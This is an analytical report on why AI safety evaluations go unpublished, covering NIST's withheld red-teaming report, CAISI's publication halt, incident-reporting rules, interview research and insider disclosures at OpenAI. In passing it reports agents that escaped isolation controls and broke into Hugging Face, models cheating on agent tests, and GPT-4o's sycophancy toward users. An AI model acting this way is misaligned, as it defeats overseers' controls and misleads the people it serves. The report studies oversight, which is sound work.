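The unpublished report on the October 2024 exercise in Arlington is the best-known case in which insiders blame politics. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, ran the exercise with a government partner. The exercise tested Meta's Llama language model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. The companies had applied to take part. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the exercise aimed to find weaknesses in the systems and to judge whether a NIST document, AI 600-1, was useful for evaluating such systems. AI 600-1 lists risks from generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them.

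The testers found 139 ways to make systems disclose personal data, help with cyberattacks or give information about joining terrorist groups. They also thought some of the categories in AI 600-1 were too vague to use. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

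The date supports a political explanation. The participant who wrote *unofficial publication* places the decision in January 2025, the month the administration changed, but draws no conclusion from the timing. In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan called for revising NIST's framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. But the plan also called for red teaming of the kind the report described, so the administration can't have objected to the exercise itself.

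A former NIST staff member told WIRED that releasing this kind of study had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If that is right, the change of government can't be the whole explanation. The report also criticized NIST's own document and described flaws in products that four companies had volunteered for testing. Either could have made officials reluctant to release it under any president, though none of WIRED's sources is known to have given this as the reason.

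NIST did publish its report on the online round that preceded the Arlington event. It released the report in November 2025, well into Trump's term, so it hadn't stopped publishing red-teaming work altogether. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes seven applications submitted by five organisations, with scenarios involving television spoilers, meal plans and travel. These scenarios were politically harmless, which fits the account of WIRED's sources, but they were also much less likely to help an attacker. The comparison therefore can't show whether NIST left the Arlington results unpublished for political or security reasons.

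The participants' testimony is strong evidence that a finished report exists, because they wrote it, but they are less likely to know why officials withheld it. If officials were trying to avoid a conflict they expected, there may never have been an order from above or a document recording the reason.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, part of NIST, used to publish some of its findings. One write-up described how AI models cheat on tests of their ability to act as agents, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter.

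National security was part of the reason. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had argued that security should play a larger role in evaluating models, and some new models could carry out cyberattacks. But some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

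OpenAI had called for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities. This shows that a developer may want a stronger government tester, but not that OpenAI wanted the tester to publish more.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said CAISI kept testing models after the halt. The instruction therefore increased the number of unpublished results more than it reduced the number of tests.

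Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In a related request on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. The administration had also completed a voluntary framework for evaluating such models without disclosing its contents or who had seen it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

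Questions from the opposition have produced little. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She set a deadline of 6 November. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) doesn't mention CAISI, so it is evidence of how the department treats her requests in general.

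The centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still not publishing its research on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The pause, which officials had tied to implementing an executive order, had lasted about five months. The centre had no permanent leader. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

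CAISSI still publishes advice on how developers should test their models, but not the results of its own tests of those models. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in releasing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

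The UK AI Security Institute publishes more, but not everything. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), issued under its earlier name, says that the institute will publish a selection of results but keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. When it published results for five models in May 2024, it labelled them with colours instead of naming them. Some of its findings appear in developers' own documents. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.

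Some of this difference comes from funding. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. Those companies choose how their system cards word the institute's findings.

### Incident reports that the public can't read

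When laws require developers to report incidents, the reports go mostly to officials, not the public. The table compares the main rules, and its last row describes the voluntary American practices from October.

| Rules | What developers report | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | An annual summary from 2027, with incidents anonymised and combined |
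| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | State officials | Annual reports from a state oversight office |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine release of individual reports |
| US federal practices | Control incidents and near misses, voluntarily | CAISSI and the NSA | Details from the developer "where appropriate" |

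The EU law also requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Officials can still use this information to warn other developers, investigate a company or identify recurring failures, but outside researchers can't check whether they do.

The federal practices cover near misses, some of which California's law leaves out. They define a control incident as AI agents taking significant, uninstructed actions that break their operator's rules or security measures. This definition is useful, but developers can ignore it. Those that follow the practices will send their reports to a centre that has stopped publishing its findings.

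The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The order also asked Kratsios and another adviser to draft a national standard that would override state AI laws. When Kratsios appeared before Congress the following month, he gave few details about the standard. If it dropped the duty to report incidents, officials would lose this record too.

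### The case for withholding

The best argument for confidentiality is METR's objection that a company required to publish what it finds may stop looking hard. It may also describe each incident as narrowly as the law allows. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the US have sent NASA confidential reports of near misses, and people in aviation trust the system enough to keep using it.

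NASA removes identifying details from aviation safety reports and publishes many of the individual reports in a searchable database. This protects the identity of the person reporting without keeping the event secret. The same approach would be harder in AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, so a description of an unusual incident may identify the company even without its name. California's decision to report incidents in aggregate is understandable for that reason, although it removes most of what a researcher would want to study.

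Another argument is that a safety finding can guide misuse. If a government reports that one model gives much better help with a biological weapon than the others, it tells attackers which model to use, even if it withholds the method. The Government Accountability Office dealt with a similar problem by replacing the names of AI platforms with letters, but readers then couldn't hold any company responsible for its result.

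For most tests, though, the tester could remove the dangerous details and still disclose that the test took place and what it found. In a short notice, the tester could give the model, the type of risk, the dates, the access it had and whether the result was worrying, and explain what it had removed and why. SB 53 already works partly like this. A developer may redact the documents that the law requires it to publish if this protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the removed material for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify the redactions. The five senators similarly asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

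Publishing only "no serious concerns" could mislead readers, because they wouldn't know whether the test could have found any. But they would at least know there was a test to ask about. In a few cases even the subject of a test may be too sensitive to mention, for example if it would reveal what intelligence agencies know about a weapon. That exception doesn't apply to the Arlington report, because NIST could have published the number of vulnerabilities, the types of harm and the testers' criticisms of AI 600-1 without describing any attacks.

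The reply would also do little to reassure somebody who distrusts the organisation making the redactions. A company or government that wants to hide an embarrassing result can call it a security risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the full report to an independent third party. That would help with a company's redactions, but it would help less with a government's if the third party were one of its own agencies, as CAISI is.

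## What can researchers learn by interviewing the people who ran the tests?

The people who ran an unpublished evaluation know what they tested and what they found, and some of them will tell a researcher. They may also know why the result was never published, which companies rarely explain in public. How much a researcher learns depends on who agrees to talk, on what terms, and how the researcher uses their answers.

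### Who agrees to talk

Researchers usually start by listing people who might know something and writing to them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied how technology companies put their AI ethics principles into practice. They compiled a list of 85 professionals, asked the people they interviewed for more names, and took suggestions from LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm. They contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries about privacy, and some gave no reason.

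More than five in six of the people contacted are missing from the study. This matters because people who have signed agreements not to discuss a test are more likely than most both to refuse an interview and to know about an unpublished test.

Suppose 100 people work on safety evaluations, and 20 of them know of a worrying result that their company never published. If 5% of those 20 agree to an interview, compared with 25% of the other 80, a researcher will speak to 21 people on average, and one will know of such a result. The researcher would then estimate the share at about 5%, when it is actually 20%. Now suppose the 20 are angry about what happened, so half agree to an interview, compared with 10% of the others. The researcher will speak to 18 people on average, and 10 of them (56%) will know of such a result.

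So refusals can bias a study in either direction. They most affect estimates of how common something is. One well-placed participant may still be enough to show that an unpublished result exists.

Researchers can sometimes guess which way their sample of interviewees is biased. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work on self-driving cars, each from a different organisation, about crash and near-crash data. They recruited through personal networks because companies guard their intellectual property and an open call proved difficult. They warn that this may have favoured people who are more willing to discuss proprietary work. If so, the people they missed are probably more secretive, and the study if anything understates its main finding, that companies don't want to share safety data.

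The direction of the bias is harder to guess for Ali and colleagues. The employees with the most to fear probably refused to be interviewed, which would make the job look safer than it is. But contented employees may have had little reason to give up an hour, which would make it look worse than it is.

In snowball sampling, researchers ask each participant to suggest others. This reaches people who appear on no public list, and an introduction from a trusted colleague makes them more likely to agree to an interview. But people suggest their friends, who have often heard the same stories.

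This is a particular problem in AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined how the field develops and spreads its ideas through online communities, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of a community. According to its summary, they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. In such a community, five people who describe the same cancelled evaluation may all have heard about it from one colleague, so an interviewer should ask each of them whether they were there.

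### Questions, names and quotations

Most of these studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares a list of questions but can follow up on the answers. The prepared questions let researchers compare participants. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts a standard list of questions, beginning with whether there will be human-level AI. The interviewer avoided technical detail, so the answers are evidence of what experts believe rather than which tests they have run.

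Follow-up questions matter more for unpublished tests, because researchers can't ask by name about tests they haven't heard of. It is better to ask participants what they wanted to test but couldn't, or which results they presented only within the company.

What participants hear beforehand also affects their answers. Ali and colleagues told people they were interested in "organizational barriers and challenges", which invites complaints. They partly made up for this by interviewing four people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics. A director outside the ethics teams, whom they call Siva, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and denied that ethical problems had come up around launches. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology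 companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is too small to prove much, but the ethics staff might not have known how few of their colleagues had heard of them.

Before the interview, the researcher and participant agree on how the researcher may use what the participant says. The agreement may let the researcher name the participant, quote them only under a description such as "a former safety researcher", or use the information only as a lead to confirm elsewhere. Ali and colleagues changed the names of people and companies. Four of their 25 participants still refused to be recorded, so the evidence from those interviews is the interviewer's notes. Sandhaus and colleagues keep their transcripts private and describe employers only with general terms such as "vehicle manufacturer".

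Researchers often have to make such promises to get an interview. As a result, readers can't check the quotations or tell whether anonymous engineers in two different studies are the same person. The promises are also hard to keep in a small industry. Sandhaus and colleagues thank staff at named companies and research centres for taking part or suggesting other participants, and someone who knows the industry could probably narrow down who said what. In AI, a job title and a year may be enough to identify somebody who tested a leading model.

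After transcribing the recordings, researchers label each passage by topic, which they call coding, and group the labels into themes. For the study of self-driving cars, two researchers drew up the first labels and later sorted them into groups. Coding makes it harder for one vivid quotation to dominate the findings, but the themes are still an interpretation. Ali and colleagues first read their material with open questions, then reread it using a theory about organisations whose official policies diverge from what their staff do. A team with a different theory might have found other themes in the same interviews, but outsiders can't test this while the transcripts stay private.

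Some researchers also send participants their quotations before publication. Participants can then correct technical mistakes and remove identifying details, but they can also withdraw their most revealing statements after reconsidering or talking to a lawyer. A reasonable compromise is to let participants correct facts and protect their identity, and to report how many quotations changed. Neither Ali's team nor Sandhaus's describes sending quotations to participants, though Sandhaus and colleagues say they lightly edited quotations for readability without changing the meaning.

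### What staff say about the reasons

Interviews are most useful for learning people's reasons. Earlier work on self-driving cars had attributed the lack of data sharing mainly to practical obstacles, such as privacy law and the volume of data. The people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed thought these obstacles were manageable. Most already blurred the faces of people on the road, for example, and the researchers came to think privacy might be just an excuse. All the participants saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that so many companies' cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

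Participants feared that competitors would learn from the data how their company defined danger, how it had built its machine learning systems and where those systems failed. A rival could work this out from which events the company had collected and how it had labelled them. One engineer explained that a cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car usually ends up lying on the ground, so his team used a person on the ground as a sign of a serious collision. Competitors would be able to see this useful trick in the data. Participants also worried about legal liability.

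Someone relying only on the companies' public statements might never have learned this, because a company can cite privacy without anyone contradicting it. But the 12 participants were mostly engineers and researchers, and executives and lawyers often decide whether to release data, so the study is strong evidence of what technical staff believe about their employers' motives but weaker evidence of the motives themselves.

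Ali and colleagues found reasons why some tests may never take place or may leave no usable record. Managers put product launches first, companies rewarded staff for improving measures such as revenue and user numbers, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. One participant, James, had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to look for proof that the platform was connected with real-world harm, strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He saw none while he was there, and the company's data systems offered little help in finding any.

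James also had three bosses in three months, and couldn't get the information that would have kept him from repeating earlier projects. A company may not have a full record of its own tests. If a team breaks up before anyone writes up its work, its former members may be the only source.

Another participant, Kate, said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Someone searching the company's files for those words could easily miss her work, but an interviewer can learn both a test's results and what staff called it.

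The study appeared in June 2023 and covers ethics staff in general, so its findings may not apply to the specialised teams that now test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

### Asking AI developers' staff about unpublished research

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, examines those developers directly. Its author asked two former OpenAI employees and two Anthropic researchers about their companies' publication practices, and added public comments by other staff. For Google DeepMind, the post relies on the Financial Times report about the company's embargo. The inquiry was informal and had far fewer sources than the academic studies.

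Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the company does publish most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing all of OpenAI's safety work, and he saw the company focus on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias. For example, if OpenAI had published 20 of 80 projects on practical risks and 15 of 20 on existential risk, it would have published most of its work on existential risk but only 35% of its safety work overall.

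Staff also gave different accounts of pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao said he doesn't feel such pressure, but that he may be unusual and an average colleague doing his work might not agree. A written publication policy would probably not reveal these differences, because it sets the same rule for everyone and the resistance seems to depend on the person and the project.

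One of the former employees, a policy researcher, said approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. If that is common, the published literature will overrepresent solved problems, although outside researchers most need to hear about the unsolved ones. The other former employee said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, was mostly free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

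The two Anthropic researchers gave similar answers, one in late 2023 and the other in 2025. The first said the company's policy was to publish safety research even at some commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The second said researchers were generally free to publish but weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if they had described particular decisions, because two employees can repeat a company's official position in good faith.

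The post's author acknowledges these limits. The author is confident that developers keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and says innocent explanations "may well suffice". The evidence doesn't support much more than that. Interviewing 40 people instead of four would help clarify the reasons, but it still wouldn't show what share of safety research goes unpublished, because each person mainly sees their own team's work.

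### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In it, OpenAI described how it trains and reviews its updates, and admitted that it had released this one despite the doubts of some expert testers.

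Six months later, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they were afraid of losing their jobs. The table compares the two accounts.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
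|---|---|---|
| Trial with users | The small group who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | The Model Behavior team felt HH was off and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Cause | A new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
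| Timing | Release on 24 and 25 April, a partial fix late on 27 April, and a full rollback from 28 April that took about 24 hours | Release on 25 April and a decision to withdraw HH by 27 April |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic but had gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI wanted to keep |
| What came next | A promise to treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch | An internal memo in October with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year |

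OpenAI's account is better on the technical cause and the dates, as one would expect from people with access to the logs. It also lists the stages of review and which tests could block a launch. The interviews are better on who objected, what the company stood to gain from the update, and why it went back to a version with the same fault.

The accounts agree on the most important point, that testers had doubts and OpenAI released the update because users liked it. They differ on whether anyone had identified the problem as sycophancy. Three employees told the Times about the Slack channel, and the article implies that it existed before the release. OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, but also that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Both accounts may be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody recorded it in the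 formal results. The channel's creation date and first messages would largely settle the question, and would be much better evidence than employees' recollections of the order of events half a year later.

The figure of 40 employees is also less impressive than it looks, because any one claim comes from only a few of them. The article attributes the results of the user trial to four employees, the Slack channel to three, and the team's feeling that HH was off to one of its members. Even the four employees could all be repeating one colleague's account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries deserve credit for giving these numbers, since many journalists write only "people familiar with the matter".

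Some claims don't depend on anonymous sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which supports the claim that GG had the same fault. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, spoke on the record about the emergency meeting at which staff tried to work out what had gone wrong.

The interviews also revealed a much older test. In 2020 OpenAI let other companies build on its language model, and one of them, Replika, offered chatbot companions to which some users became deeply attached. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika should keep its access, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told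 the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

Her account, which she gave under her own name, is good evidence that someone at OpenAI had tested for this danger five years before the scandal. But researchers can learn little from it about how dangerous the model was, because the article doesn't report how many questions she asked or how often the answers were harmful. "Sometimes" could mean 2% of the time or 40%, so nobody could use her account to judge whether later models were safer.

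The precise figures in the article come from data, not recollection. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. No employee could have worked out that number just from reading troubling conversations.

An interviewer who can't get numbers can still ask where they are kept. A regulator or lawyer requesting documents could cite the names HH and GG, the Slack channel and the memos about Replika.

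## What do insiders disclose on their own initiative, and what keeps others silent?

Some insiders come forward about unpublished tests without being asked, and they decide what to disclose, to whom and when. They can lose their jobs for it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext for punishing people who were outspoken about safety or worked with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared its intellectual property.

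### Ways of coming forward

An employee who leaks to a journalist anonymously can be specific about a test and its dates, but the anonymity usually prevents readers from judging how the employee knew. The leaker has often broken a confidentiality agreement, and could be fired or sued if the company identifies them.

People who resign tend to write in general terms under their own names. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a good position to know, but he didn't name a test or a model, so readers had nothing specific to check. A general complaint also protects the writer because it reveals no confidential information.

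Memoirs and blog posts often come from people without a grievance. Calvin French-Owen wrote in a blog post a few weeks after leaving OpenAI that most of its safety work goes unpublished. He thought outsiders underrated that work and wanted the company to publish more of it. His remark is more credible because he wasn't trying to embarrass anyone. But he had worked on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and not on a safety team, and he gave no figures.

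An employee takes less legal risk by giving confidential documents to a regulator than to a newspaper, but the public normally doesn't see what the regulator receives. In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. The public knows about the complaint because the Washington Post obtained a letter describing it.

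Witnesses in court testify under oath, face questions from both sides' lawyers, and generally can't use a confidentiality agreement to avoid answering. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for human-level AI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. An anonymous source attacking OpenAI would have had little reason to volunteer that. But lawyers ask about what matters to the case, and they may never mention the test a researcher wants to know about.

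### A week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week that spring. Three anonymous people told the paper, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that the company could launch the model in May. The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's new protocol for catching catastrophic risks. One of the three said "we basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

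An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, whom the Post didn't name, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

So the critics and the company agree about the schedule. Fortune (2024) later reported that testing took nine days, citing people familiar with the situation. The difference between the two figures is small and may be due to different starting points.

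They disagree about whether the tests were good enough, and the leak is less helpful on this question. Even the employees who were dismayed by the rush had expected GPT-4o to pass. The representative described preparations that the critics' account leaves out. The team had held "dry runs" in the weeks before, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the new version produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier one that the team had already tested. That plan makes the party weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears, because OpenAI could have launched one version or the other whatever the tests found. Still, the company's safety advisers had limited time to analyse the results, and the representative had to warn them of this in advance.

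OpenAI has also described a much longer testing period. In a submission published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it stated that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. This doesn't contradict the Post's sources, because the red teamers were working with a series of unfinished versions, whereas the leak concerned a particular set of tests on a nearly finished model. A reader who saw only the company's submission would think that testing had been unhurried, and might think from the leak alone that the model was tested for only a week.

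The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggests that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers thought people exaggerated the dangers of current models. But managers might also have taken the dangers seriously and believed that a well-prepared team could finish testing in a week, as the representative maintained. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need the test plan and a list of anything the team dropped to save time.

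Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that calling this reduced testing wasn't very fair. The Financial Times report makes it more likely that the GPT-4o schedule was part of a pattern, but it can't show that the 2024 tests missed anything.

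### The GPT-4 trial in India

When current and former AI company staff published an open letter about the right to warn the public in June 2024, journalists asked them for examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft committee that reviewed models before release. Some OpenAI staff believed that this version ran on GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo was repeating what he had heard inside OpenAI. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the trial had used GPT-4.

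Part of the story had been public for more than a year. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post the following February, when the new Bing was alarming users in the United States. It couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those American users were getting. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. Outsiders could tell that Microsoft had run a trial and that it had probably gone badly for some users, but not which model Microsoft had used or whether anyone had approved it.

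After the Times published its article, Shaw withdrew Microsoft's denial and conceded that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the reversal almost two years later, after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, but it is a brief second-hand account and appears to have the order of events wrong.

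People on OpenAI's side have given the same account of the missing review. Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports, based on insider accounts, that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved trial. According to Madhyamam, one of those directors, Tasha McCauley, heard about the trial informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence, because these accounts may share a source and the company had no reason to admit a lapse that hadn't happened.

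Microsoft's policy document states that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them to review several models, including GPT-4. This is compatible with Shaw's admission, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the trial in India and before the public release. But a reader of that passage alone would probably assume the board reviewed GPT-4 before any member of the public used it.

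Not all the insiders think the trial was dangerous. Campbell told the court that the model did not present a huge risk. She objected because she thinks companies need to get used to following their safety procedures before the technology becomes more powerful. This makes her a more credible witness on the missing approval, since someone trying to damage OpenAI might have exaggerated the danger too.

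### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In late September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The warnings came months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures, according to the article, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

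This claim is stronger than the one about GPT-4o because the Times had seen the messages. The email was written before the breach, so it can't reflect hindsight. The headline is slightly misleading because, according to the article, the executives did answer. They heard the warning and put the release date first, which is arguably worse than not reading it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and needed to improve its security practices faster. As far as the article records, he did not dispute that the emails existed.

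OpenAI had already acknowledged a month earlier, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that models running with reduced safeguards had got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to the technical report it released the same day, agents had earlier communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in internal software in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI's own account therefore supports the employees' general complaint about monitoring, but it doesn't show that the measures they wanted would have prevented the breach or that pressure to release models caused the company's inaction.

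Selection also affects warnings like these. Suppose employees send executives 50 warnings in a year, and one describes something that then happens. Journalists will look for that one, and the employees who sent it will be keen to share it. Readers will see that the executives ignored it, but not that they had to guess which of the 50 mattered. This excuses OpenAI less than it would most companies, since its agents had already misbehaved by early July. But a researcher would want to see the other emails to judge the executives fairly.

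### What keeps people quiet

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason to stay silent. That month Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many staff was worth far more than their savings. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth.

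After the report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it wouldn't enforce those promises against people who raised safety concerns.

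Under these agreements, many former OpenAI employees had promised not to complain about the company and could not explain why they were silent. A researcher who found few complaints from them in 2023 might therefore have mistaken their silence for a good sign. A threat can keep former employees silent even if the company never carries it out.

Confidentiality agreements are more common and easier to justify, because companies have real secrets to protect. But unpublished safety evaluations are usually confidential too. An employee who wants to reveal that a test took place may be unable to do so without revealing something the agreement covers, such as the abilities of an unreleased model.

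Immigration rules make speaking out much riskier for staff from abroad than for their American colleagues. Someone in the US on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Anonymity offers limited protection in small teams. If only six people saw a result, the company has six suspects as soon as it appears in a newspaper. The three fired researchers warned in their letter that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI issued a public statement and sent an internal memo, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The public evidence doesn't show who is right about the reasons for the dismissals. But the effect on colleagues depends less on that than on whether they know which conversations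 with outsiders are allowed, because the cautious choice for anyone unsure is to have none.

Some employees keep quiet because they know too little to report. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" even inside the company, and that it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises. Conscientious people in that position will hesitate to make an accusation, so those who speak may be the most confident employees, who aren't necessarily the best informed.

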